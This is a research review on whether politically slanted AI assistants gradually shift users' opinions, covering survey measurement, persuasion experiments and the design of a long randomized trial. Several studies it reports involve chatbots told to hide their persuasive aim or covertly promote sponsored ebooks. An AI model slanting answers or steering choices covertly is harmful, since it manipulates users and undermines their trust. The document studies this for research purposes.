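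Other trials of repeated use also concern feelings and well-being. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, which had some effect on people's attachment to it. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much people enjoyed using it or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend instead of a tool and to think AI is conscious. Akbulut and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to flattering advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives.

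None of these studies tested whether the chatbot changed anyone's politics. They are still relevant because one obstacle to cumulative influence is that friends and family counter gradual changes in a person's opinions. Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. If heavy users came to rely on an assistant instead of these conversations, friends and family would have less influence on their opinions. The finding is slim evidence that this happens, because it covers only five days and concerns self-reported comfort rather than how often people asked for advice.

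### Does familiarity make people easier to persuade?

Together, the Italian and DeepMind trials suggest how long use could increase an assistant's influence. Daily use seems to make people feel closer to a chatbot and rate it as more competent. People who trust language models report more opinion change after talking to one. If use builds trust and trust makes people easier to persuade, each conversation would have a slightly larger effect than the last. The accumulation models, which assume constant or shrinking effects, would then underestimate the total.

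The second link, from trust to persuasion, is the doubtful one. In the Italian data, people with higher trust also reported more change, but that doesn't establish that raising one person's trust would make that person more persuadable. The DeepMind trial measured how close people felt to a chatbot that gave relationship advice and how competent they thought it was. People can find an assistant, like a friend, excellent on that subject and still ignore it on others.

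Kalla's trial offers a rough check on the idea that trust builds up and makes later persuasion more effective. The total effect of 0.034 SD already includes any such gain over the eight weeks, so either the gain was very small or there were hardly any slanted answers for it to amplify.

The second check uses the group that had eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot before the overt conversation. If familiarity greatly increased persuasion, that conversation should have moved people much more than conversations in experiments where people were using the chatbot for the first time. It moved them by 21 percentage points. In the Chen experiment of August 2025, newly introduced chatbots moved people by 20.3 points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The effect in SDs, 0.36, is also unremarkable. It equals 9 to 11 points on a scale with an SD of 25 to 30, and the British average was 9.4.

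The comparison is loose because the policies, the participants and probably the models differed, and the overt conversation may have felt unlike the assistant people were used to. Those differences could easily mask a modest gain in persuasion from familiarity, but they would be less likely to mask a doubling, and there is no sign of one after two months.

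## What attitude surveys register and what they miss

Most of the experiments described so far end with participants rating one policy or candidate, usually within minutes of the conversation. Both readings rely on these ratings, which may be a poor guide to what people think and want. The ratings can overstate persuasion if participants report a change that hasn't happened, and understate it if participants change in ways the survey doesn't ask about.

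### Answers that please the researcher

A participant who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot arguing for rent control can guess what result the researchers hope for. If some adjust their answers to match, the measured shift includes a demand effect.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested how readily participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five published political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told some, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. On average, this didn't change their responses. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some participants money to answer as the researchers hoped. The offer made a difference in some cases, but not when they pooled all the experiments.

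A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays the less flattering explanation that participants may not have noticed what the researchers told them. Inattention would offer less protection in chatbot experiments, where people have to read and reply. Mummolo and Peterson also expected online surveys to be fairly safe because participants never meet a researcher whose cues they could pick up, and because each person sees only one version of the experiment and would have to work out the rest. Neither reason holds up well with a persuasive chatbot, because participants talk with a partner that argues for the answer that would confirm the hypothesis.

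In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large demand effects could be by changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 SD, which they consider modest. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 27, that is about 3.5 points. A demand effect of that size would account for over a third of the average British shift of 9.4 points and would exceed the shift of 2 to 3 points on the American candidates. The bounds come from different tasks, so they don't refute the American result, but they show that small effects need better protection against demand than large ones do.

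The same correction would narrow the gap between the overt and stealth effects in Kalla's eight-week trial, since the desired answer was obvious in the overt conversation but hard to guess from the hidden slant. Subtracting 0.13 SD from the overt effect of 0.36 leaves 0.23, still nearly seven times the stealth effect.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot about issues on which the British experiment had found relatively strong effects. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points when they saw no disclosure and 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

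Spelling out the aim halved the effect, which suggests that participants were not mainly giving the answer they thought was wanted. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The third group therefore learned little about which answer was wanted and more about the concealment. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and argued back more in their heads, which could have outweighed any wish to please.

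The result also suggests a bias in the other direction. If people resist persuasion when they recognise it, experiments that make the attempt obvious will understate the effect the same arguments could have unannounced. This resistance may not generalise far, since warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments.

Asking the same question before and after a conversation might also distort the answers, for example because people want to look consistent. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that asking twice made estimates more precise without biasing the average effect.

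Another check uses people known to have given false answers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which 73% of participants guessed that the research concerned creators' effects on political attitudes. The researchers compared participants' claims about voting with official records and found that 28% had said they voted when they hadn't. The experiment's effects on political positions were nearly identical for these participants and for those who had told the truth. Wanting to look like a good citizen differs somewhat from wanting to help a researcher, but the two probably overlap.

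### A follow-up in disguise

The best protection is to ask again when participants don't know the question is related to the experiment. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, did this with 811 Americans, none of whom started at the middle of a seven-point scale on US support for Ukraine. About half talked for six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that tried to move them to the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. The others talked with a chatbot that discussed the subject and affirmed their views. The first group ended up 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the second, or about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale.

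A month later, Walter invited the same people to a survey made to look unrelated, with a different researcher's account, a new design and filler questions. About 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Few of them can have been trying to please a researcher they didn't recognise, so such experiments measure at least some change in opinion. It is less clear how much of the change the persuasive chatbot caused, because Walter had instructed the other chatbot to leave people more confident in their views, which may have kept some of them from changing their minds.

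If an effect lasts, that is evidence that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted, even when the survey isn't disguised. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about the contests between AI and human persuaders, where a small effect remained after a median of ten months. Few people would remember what a researcher had seemed to want for that long.

### Opinions made up on the spot

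An honest survey answer can be a poor guide to a person's opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and answered more or less at random. Other researchers, including Bartels, attribute much of the instability in answers to error in the questions.

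Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a middle position in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer survey questions based on whichever come to mind. A landlord's complaint might come to mind one day and a friend's rent increase the next.

On this account, after nine minutes of argument for rent control, a person sincerely reports more support for it than they would have an hour earlier. Their answer then drifts back as other considerations return to mind.

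A rating taken minutes after a conversation partly reflects what the person has just read, which supports the minimal-effects reading. But influence could still accumulate. If each conversation leaves one or two considerations that the person can recall months later, the mix of considerations behind their answers slowly changes, and so does their average answer.

### One shift on three scales

Even when a shift is real, its apparent size depends on the unit. The next table shows what happens when everyone in three imaginary groups moves up by 10 points, with crossing 50 counted as changing sides. Opinions in the first group form a bell curve around the middle. The second group is split into two equal camps centered on 25 and 75, each with an SD of 10. The third group has loosely held opinions that bunch just below the middle.

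| Group before the conversation | Shift in points | Shift in SD | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, average 50, SD 27 | 10 | 0.37 | 14 in 100 |
| Two camps, average 50, overall SD 27 | 10 | 0.37 | 3 in 100 |
| Bunched, average 45, SD 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 38 in 100 |

The shift looks identical in all three groups when measured in scale points. When measured in standard deviations, it looks largest in the group whose members mostly agreed with one another at the start. The number of people who change sides depends on how many started near the dividing line between support and opposition. That count should matter most to a campaign manager, but it is the least informative measure of how much anyone's thinking changed.

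Counting the people who change sides can also hide a gradual shift in attitudes. Suppose the two camps have further conversations, and each moves people another 10 points. After the first, 3 people in 100 have changed sides; after the second, 15; and after the third, 35. Voting intentions alone would show almost nothing at first and then a sudden swing, although attitudes shifted by the same amount each time. With saturation, the later shifts would be smaller, but voting intentions would still lag behind attitudes.

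The SD also has a weakness, because random error in the answers inflates it. Bartels put random error at around 40% of the variation in most political opinions. If that applies to a scale with an SD of 27, the SD of people's underlying opinions is only about 21, and a 10-point shift is 0.48 SD instead of 0.37. Noisy questions therefore produce smaller standardised effects even when people's opinions move just as far.

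The same experimental result can look large or small depending on the unit used to report it. In the June 2026 contests (18,978 conversations with 6,923 people), Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of those who initially opposed the assigned stance supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The average shift of about 14 points sounds far less dramatic. Some of the 48% would also have switched sides without the AI because their opinions were unstable.

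In Walter's experiment, by contrast, only 0.5% of participants switched sides. The chatbot was trying to bring people to the middle, and pushing them past it would have been a failure, so the low figure doesn't show that it was ineffective. In a third case, Kalla's overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD on a broad attitude scale and by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If attitudes were normally distributed, a shift of 0.36 SD would move at most 14 people in 100 across the threshold between no and yes. Either an unusual number of people started close to that threshold, or answers to the yes-or-no question shifted more than those on the broader scale.

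### Changes that a policy rating leaves out

A person can keep the same opinion but hold it less firmly. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 reinforce, challenge or neutrally discuss people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration over three rounds of conversation. They measured the confidence of 1,293 adults immediately afterwards and again 10 to 21 days later. The AI lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect persisted, but it was less reliable at raising confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint that seems to describe the same experiment, reports 1,968 participants (perhaps everyone in the first survey) and no evidence that the AI strengthened confidence.

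This is some evidence against the version of the cumulative-influence reading in which agreeable assistants make people more and more sure of themselves. However, people who start out very confident have little room to become more so, and three rounds of agreement are a poor test of what a year of it would do.

If people weigh new information against their existing beliefs, as Bartels's model assumes, someone who has become less sure of a belief will change it more at the next exposure. That would make a slanted assistant more persuasive, but also the friends and newspapers that contradict it.

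Policy ratings also don't show how much someone cares about the policy. A voter who agrees with one party about taxes and with the other about immigration can switch parties without changing either opinion, by coming to care more about immigration. The experiment on X's feed found a shift in which issues people prioritised, but no change in party identification.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise the field for treating persuasion as short-term attitude change. They would also include changes in how people look for information. The DeepMind trial found a change of this kind, since five days of use made people more willing to ask a chatbot for advice. Average ratings can also conceal resistance. When Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against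 conspiracy theories, they found that the participants most invested in a theory often resisted, some by calling the chatbot naive.

An assistant might also influence opinions on subjects that researchers didn't ask about. Defenders of the cumulative-influence reading are right that a study of one policy can't rule this out. But asking about more subjects makes false positives more likely. If an assistant has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes and researchers test each at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. So anyone who thinks the influence lies outside the usual questions should say in advance which opinions they expect to change.

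### When the answer costs something

Researchers have rarely measured anything but stated attitudes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven eligible studies up to May 2025 that compared language models with human persuaders. Of the 12 effects in those studies, ten concerned attitudes, one concerned intentions, and one concerned behaviour, which was whether people followed advice in a quiz. Two of the ten attitude measures were ratings of how effective a message seemed, which are even less direct evidence of a change of mind.

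Several studies have since gone beyond attitude surveys. In the last part of their June 2026 research, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised 21.3p more per person and the canvassers 6.6p more.

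In the first version of the paper, the AI's effect was nearly three times the canvassers', and these figures make it slightly more than three times. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The gap of about 15p is much more certain. Politeness towards a researcher is a less convincing explanation here than it would be for a rating, because people donated real money, though the sums were small.

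In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. They asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD, so anyone who measured only attitudes would have thought the AI had little influence.

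The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected.

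The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which casts doubt on treating a signature as stronger proof of persuasion than a rating. The AI seems to have got these people to act on a preference they already had, which matters a great deal to a campaign but is not a change in what they want.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that AI did change what people chose. The researchers let 2,012 regular readers pick an ebook to keep and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide the promotion, 40.7% chose one, and few people could identify the promoted books.

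Participants could then swap their book for $1. Roughly a third kept the book, and people the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, or around one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

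Most of the people who had wanted the book still wanted it after they learned about the steering. But they were choosing among books they may never have heard of, and a slight push can decide a choice like that. Choosing one thriller over another because a chatbot praised it is a much smaller change than acquiring a taste for thrillers.

### A changed answer or a changed preference

Preferences guide choices, so a new preference should show when a person has to give something up for it. Having to give something up discourages polite answers. The preference should still be there when the arguments are no longer fresh in the person's mind, because a delay excludes opinions made up on the spot. It should also appear away from the AI and the researchers, where nothing reminds the person of what someone wanted to hear.

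| Study | Cost to the participant | Delay | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | None | About a month | Survey that looked unrelated | Effect still significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Name and email address | None | Separate website | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signed |
| Salvi and colleagues, ebooks | $1 | None | Same study | Most who kept their book did so again after the reveal |
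| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Up to £1 | About 4.5 months | Follow-up survey by the same team | No detectable effect |

None of these studies meets all three conditions. The study in the last row comes closest. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donation participants a second £1 bonus months later and asked them to decide again. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. This favours the minimal-effects reading, but only for a single appeal to give money on the spot, which may always have been unlikely to change how much someone values a charity.

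The conditions are also strict enough to miss real changes. Someone may sincerely come to favour a higher minimum wage but go years without having to give anything up for that opinion. Walter offered participants links and draft messages for contacting their representative in Congress, but so few people used them that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

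## Studies that could settle the question

The two readings differ most over what happens after the first couple of months, and no trial has followed users of a slanted assistant that far. Kalla's study ended at eight weeks, when the models of accumulation still predict nearly the same total. A longer trial could distinguish between them, and researchers have already tried most of its components.

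### A longer trial

Researchers would randomly assign people to one version of an AI assistant for everyday use over at least six months. One version would have no slant. The others would lean left or right on a few policies that the researchers name in advance, regardless of what the user already thinks. Because some users would hear their own views back and others would hear the opposite, this trial, unlike Kalla's, could detect reinforcement as well as conversion.

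The slanted versions should also differ in dose, for example by slanting a quarter, half or all of the answers about those policies. If going from half to all moves people less than going from none to half, the effect is saturating.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled a dose about as finely as this trial would require. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, using a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal calculations that strengthens or weakens one trait. They made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm. A preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that the trait increased linearly with the adjustment. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes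 every weekday for four weeks. To compare repeated with single exposure, the researchers had a separate 1,506 people hold one conversation and answer questions again a month later.

People liked the moderately warm versions best, so a trial that compared only the coldest with the warmest would have missed this. A heavy political slant may put people off too, which is a reason to test several strengths of slant. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. A single-session experiment would have overstated that effect, so longer trials don't always find larger effects.

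Even if a model is instructed to slant its answers, users may never read a slanted one. Wardle and colleagues point out that each conversation depends on what the user writes and on model behavior that researchers don't control. The researchers would therefore need to log how often each policy comes up and how slanted the replies are. They could also make the policies come up more often for a random half of users by inviting them to start each day with a news summary.

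After six months, the researchers would switch a random half of the users in each slanted group to the unslanted version without telling them, and the surveys would continue. The table shows the quantity each feature of the trial would measure.

| Feature of the trial | Quantity it identifies |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to a slant, with logs of each topic | Push per exposure |
| Several doses | Saturation |
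| Logs of ordinary use, plus the random invitation to ask about news | Frequency, and the effect of raising it |
| Surveys for months after the slant stops | Permanent share |

The last feature is the most valuable. The next table extends the earlier projections from Kalla's result, under the same assumptions.

| What happens to each push | After 8 weeks (points) | After 6 months | 3 months after the slant stops |
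|---|---|---|---|
| All of it fades at one rate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 14% never fades | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| A quarter fades with a one-year half-life | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 30% never fades | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After six months of use, the first two rows differ by half a point. Three months after the slant stops, they differ by nearly a full point, because the effect in the first row has almost vanished. The second and third rows would still look alike at that stage. A survey about two years later could distinguish a permanent effect from a very slow fade, since the effect would still be 0.9 points in the second row but about 0.4 in the third.

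Some outcomes may need even longer studies. The experiment on X's feed changed people's views on current issues but not their party identification. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than a trial of several weeks allows.

### Assigned to a slant, or exposed to it

Such a trial most directly measures the intention-to-treat effect. As in Kalla's trial, this includes people who never mention the policy, so it can be much smaller than the effect on those who encounter the slant. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows how much larger a study must be as a result. Suppose door-to-door canvassers move the people they speak to by 5 percentage points but reach only a fifth of those assigned to a visit. The overall difference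 between the groups is then 1 percentage point, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers reached everyone, 3,200 would be enough.

Their remedy is to have canvassers visit the control group too, but talk about something unrelated. This identifies the people in the control group whom the canvassers could have reached, so the researchers can compare only the people who opened the door. By their formula, the study would then need to assign about 16,000 people to a visit, but survey only the 3,200 who opened the door.

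In a chatbot study, researchers can likewise use the logs to find everyone who raised the policy, in both the slanted and unslanted groups, and compare those users across groups. They should classify users by their first mention of the policy, before the assistant replied, because a slanted reply could make someone return to the subject or avoid it.

Using the logs to compare people who saw 50 slanted answers with people who saw two could mislead, even in a randomised trial, because people aren't randomly assigned to those groups. Someone who asks about taxes every week may follow politics closely, run a business or already have strong views, and any of these could explain a change in opinion. Comparing heavy and light users of assistants in an ordinary survey has the same flaw. Researchers can fairly compare heavy users who got the slanted version with heavy users who didn't, as long as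 they measured how much each person used assistants before the trial began.

A trial also needs an unslanted group because people change even without the slant. Akbulut and colleagues found that closeness to the chatbot and its perceived usefulness rose in every group, so researchers testing only one version could have attributed the rise to that version's distinctive features. Measuring the effect of using an assistant at all requires another group without one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included such a group. It assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none, and those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. But the group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so any effect of the surveys in between would look like an effect of the AI. A six-month trial should survey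 every group on the same dates.

### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or about 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

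A trial would need about 13,600 people per group to detect Kalla's 0.034 SD effect. If it also asked people's opinions beforehand, and those answers explained 70% of the variation in their later ones, it would need only about 4,100 per group, because just 30% of the variation would be left to obscure the effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston note in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that most survey experiments ask about the outcome only after the treatment.

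Whether 70% is realistic depends on the questions. In a canvassing study by Broockman and colleagues, the starting answer to one question explained about 25% of the variation in later answers, while an index of several questions explained 81%. The trial would need about 10,200 people per group at 25% and about 2,600 at 81%. The share explained would probably be lower after six months than after a few weeks, since opinions have more time to change. If a fifth of participants also drop out, the trial would need to start with about 5,100 per group to finish with 4,100.

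Assuming Kalla's trial split its 3,160 people equally, each of its three groups had about 1,050. By the same formula, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, or 0.07 SD if starting answers explain 70% of the variation in later answers.

Most experiments on chatbots are designed to detect larger effects than a faint slant would have. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* planned for a minimum of 21 participants, because its sample-size calculation assumed a large effect. That assumption may be reasonable for a single open argument, but a sample of that size would be far too small to detect the effect of a faint slant.

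Distinguishing the models of accumulation is harder than finding an effect. With the 70% adjustment, distinguishing the first two rows of the projection would take about 15,600 people per group at six months, but only about 5,400 three months after the slant stops. Raising the dose helps most. If the trial tripled the effect by slanting answers on the policy more often and getting people to ask about it more often, the 5,400 would fall to a ninth, or about 600 per group. A small high-dose group can therefore test whether effects build up at all, but measuring how far they build up in current use takes a much larger group at an ordinary dose.

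### Leavers, other assistants and friends

If people who dislike the assistant's slant drop out of the study, the slant will look more effective than it was. Suppose half of each group starts at 30 on a policy and half at 70, and the assistant favours the policy without changing anyone's mind. If a tenth of the people at 30 quit the slanted group, the average among those who remain rises from 50 to about 51, a change as large as Kalla's whole effect.

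Recording people's answers at the start would expose this error, because nobody who stayed had changed their answers. Starting answers can't correct for all the effects of dropout, since the people who leave might have responded differently from those who stay. The best protection is to keep surveying people after they stop using the assistant. Carrillo and colleagues kept 31% of their registered users through four weekly sessions, while about 89% of Kirk's participants completed four weeks of near-daily conversations. The two percentages are counted from different points in recruitment, but the second shows that heavy attrition can be avoided.

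Participants will also use other assistants. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI daily, and few of them would give up their usual assistant for a researcher's. If participants take half their political questions elsewhere, they get half the intended exposure. That dilution is realistic for a country with several competing assistants, but the trial would understate the effect if one company had nearly all the users or if the competitors leaned the same way. Researchers should at least ask participants about their other sources. In the trial described in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, the researchers planned to measure whether people watched less television or fewer other creators when they followed the assigned ones.

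Participants can also influence people outside the trial. If a participant repeats a slanted answer to their family, the family's views may shift too, and an ordinary trial would miss this. If a participant's relatives or friends are in the unslanted group, the comparison will also understate the effect on participants, because both groups' views will have shifted.

Researchers could measure this spread by assigning whole households, workplaces or small towns to one version and surveying people there who don't take part. People in the same place tend to think alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. With groups of 50, if location accounts for 2% of the variation in opinion, the trial would need about twice as many people as one that assigns people individually. A cheaper compromise is to have each participant name a friend, whom the researchers survey at the end.

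### Studies without a purpose-built assistant

A trial like this would be expensive, and people might treat a researcher's chatbot differently from the one they normally use. Several other designs use real products, but each gives researchers less control.

**Model updates and changes of default.** Companies often replace their models, and sometimes release an update to some users or countries before others. If the new model has a different slant, researchers can compare people who get it early with people who get it late, much as economists compared towns that got Fox News at different times. The survey must already be running when the update arrives, and someone has to measure the change in slant. Princeton CITP's browser extension shows how outsiders can do that in people's own accounts. This matters because the commercial products behave differently from the versions programmers can query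 directly. But an update also changes how accurate, long-winded and friendly the answers are, and late users may get it within weeks, leaving no time for effects to accumulate.

In an **encouragement design**, researchers can pay a random group to use a particular assistant or setting. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X, where users could already choose between two feeds, so the team could pay people to stay on one without the company's cooperation. About 85% said they had mostly complied, and browser data from a smaller group showed 89% compliance. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% compared with 20.9%). For assistants, memory is an obvious setting to randomise, since the Princeton audit found that it tilts answers towards the user's party.

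If only half the people in an encouragement study follow the encouragement, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many participants to detect it. The study is also limited to whatever slant the assistants already have. If two assistants differ only slightly in slant, even perfect compliance would reveal little about the effect of a strong slant.

**Donated chat logs.** People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked participants to use this right to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories, and then surveyed them. Combining the logs with surveys repeated every few months would show which political questions people ask, how slanted the answers are and how opinions change afterwards.

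Logs like these could supply the frequency needed for the models, but donors are unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI handed over their conversations, and people who had used chatbots for longer or confided more in them were more likely to do so. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but that depends on assumptions about the people who refused. Public collections of conversations are no better a guide to the population. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one consists entirely of chats that users had chosen to share through public links. Even complete logs couldn't show whether slanted answers changed people's views or people who already held certain views asked for them.

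**Company holdouts.** A company can keep a random group of users on an older or less slanted version for a year while everyone else gets the current one. Google and Pandora have run advertising experiments of this length. A company with 50 million users could hold back one in 500 of them, or 100,000 people. If a tenth of that group answered surveys before and after, it would have 10,000 respondents, well above the 4,100 needed in each group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. Independent research teams are unlikely to match that sample size.

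No AI company seems to have published a holdout that followed political attitudes, though companies do sometimes cooperate on shorter trials. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long experiment, conducted with OpenAI, that randomly assigned daily users to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. A holdout would measure only the difference between two versions, so it would miss any influence they share, however strong.

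Of these designs, the holdout comes closest to the ideal trial, and donated logs are the most useful addition to any of the others. Designs that use updates or encouragement are better suited to measuring an initial effect than effects that accumulate over years.

### Who could run it, and with what consent

Outside researchers can build a slanted chatbot on top of a commercial model, or adjust the internals of a model that anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did. But only OpenAI can adjust the internals of ChatGPT or assign its ordinary users to different versions, and it has an interest in a reassuring result. Outsiders could trust a study in which the company assigned users to versions, while independent researchers set the analysis in advance, held the survey data and published whatever they found.

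Companies also routinely test changes on users without calling it research. *The Practicalities of Running Randomized Evaluations*, which concerns trials run with partner organisations, describes the boundary between practice and research as a new ethical question. A company can release a new model without an ethics committee's approval, but a university team that helps it study the model's effect on users' politics probably needs that approval.

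Consent is hardest to obtain when a study hides the assistant's slant. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) describes the r/ChangeMyView study as a test on unsuspecting users. Exposing people to undisclosed political influence for six months without their consent would be much worse, since people tell an assistant things they would never post on a forum.

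Telling participants everything could ruin the measurement by weakening the persuasion being studied. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who read the chatbot's instructions changed their views half as much. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general and specific warnings and, according to its title, found some protection. A more limited disclosure may do less damage. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about half.

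A reasonable compromise is to tell participants at the start that they may get an assistant with a political slant, that the researchers won't say which way it leans until the end, and that they can leave at any time. Every group would read the same notice, so the comparison would stay fair, though the effects might be somewhat smaller than in ordinary life. The slant should come from what the assistant includes and emphasises, never from false claims. Randomising its direction also has an ethical advantage, because the pushes to the left and right would roughly cancel out, so the trial would be unlikely to tip an election.

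Debriefing conflicts with the withdrawal phase. If researchers reveal the slant on the day they remove it, they can't tell whether its effect faded naturally or people corrected themselves, but waiting another three months leaves people misled for longer. Researchers could debrief a random half immediately and the rest after the follow-up, which would also show whether debriefing works. In the autocomplete experiments, a warning straight afterwards did not reverse the shift, so an ethics committee shouldn't assume that a debriefing will undo the effect of six months' exposure. Offering everyone a balanced account of the policies would be better than only telling them about the slant.

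Conversation logs also need protection. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. For a six-month trial, software could record only the policy, date and slant of each reply, and leave the rest of the conversation on the user's device. Broockman and colleagues note that studies with imprecise surveys have to intervene on a large scale. A good index of starting opinions therefore has an ethical benefit, because the trial can expose fewer people to the slant.

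### Results that would count for each reading

Before the trial starts, both sides should agree on the smallest effect they would care about. A sensible threshold for a large influence on what people think is 0.1 SD after six months of ordinary use. That is 3 points on a scale with an SD of 30 and, by Kalla's conversion, about 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Someone who worries about close elections could reasonably choose 1 percentage point, but the trial would then need thousands more participants.

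A trial can show that the effect is below the 0.1 SD threshold only if its whole confidence interval lies below 0.1 SD. If the true effect were 0.034 SD, a trial with the 70% adjustment would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dose: interval entirely below 0.1 SD at six months. All doses: no growth after month three, and almost nothing left three months after the slant stops | Minimal-effects reading |
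| Ordinary dose: at least 0.1 SD, clearly above zero and still growing at month six, with a quarter or more left three months after the slant stops | Cumulative-influence reading |
| Ordinary dose: below 0.1 SD. High dose: large, growing and lasting | Minimal-effects reading for present use, cumulative-influence reading for people who ask about politics much more often |
| Interval that includes both zero and 0.1 SD | Neither |

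The choice of a quarter is a judgement, but it separates the models well. If the whole effect fades at one rate, about 6% of it remains after three months, compared with more than half under the other three models.

On present evidence, the size of the effect at six months probably won't settle the question. Projections from Kalla's result range from 0.04 to 0.08 SD at that point, so even the one most favourable to the cumulative-influence reading is below 0.1. A likely outcome is a small effect, much of which persists after the slanted answers stop. Defenders of the minimal-effects reading would be right that six months of slanted answers had changed little, but they could no longer assume that ten years would also change little. Both sides should agree beforehand that this outcome would be a reason to follow the same people for several more years.
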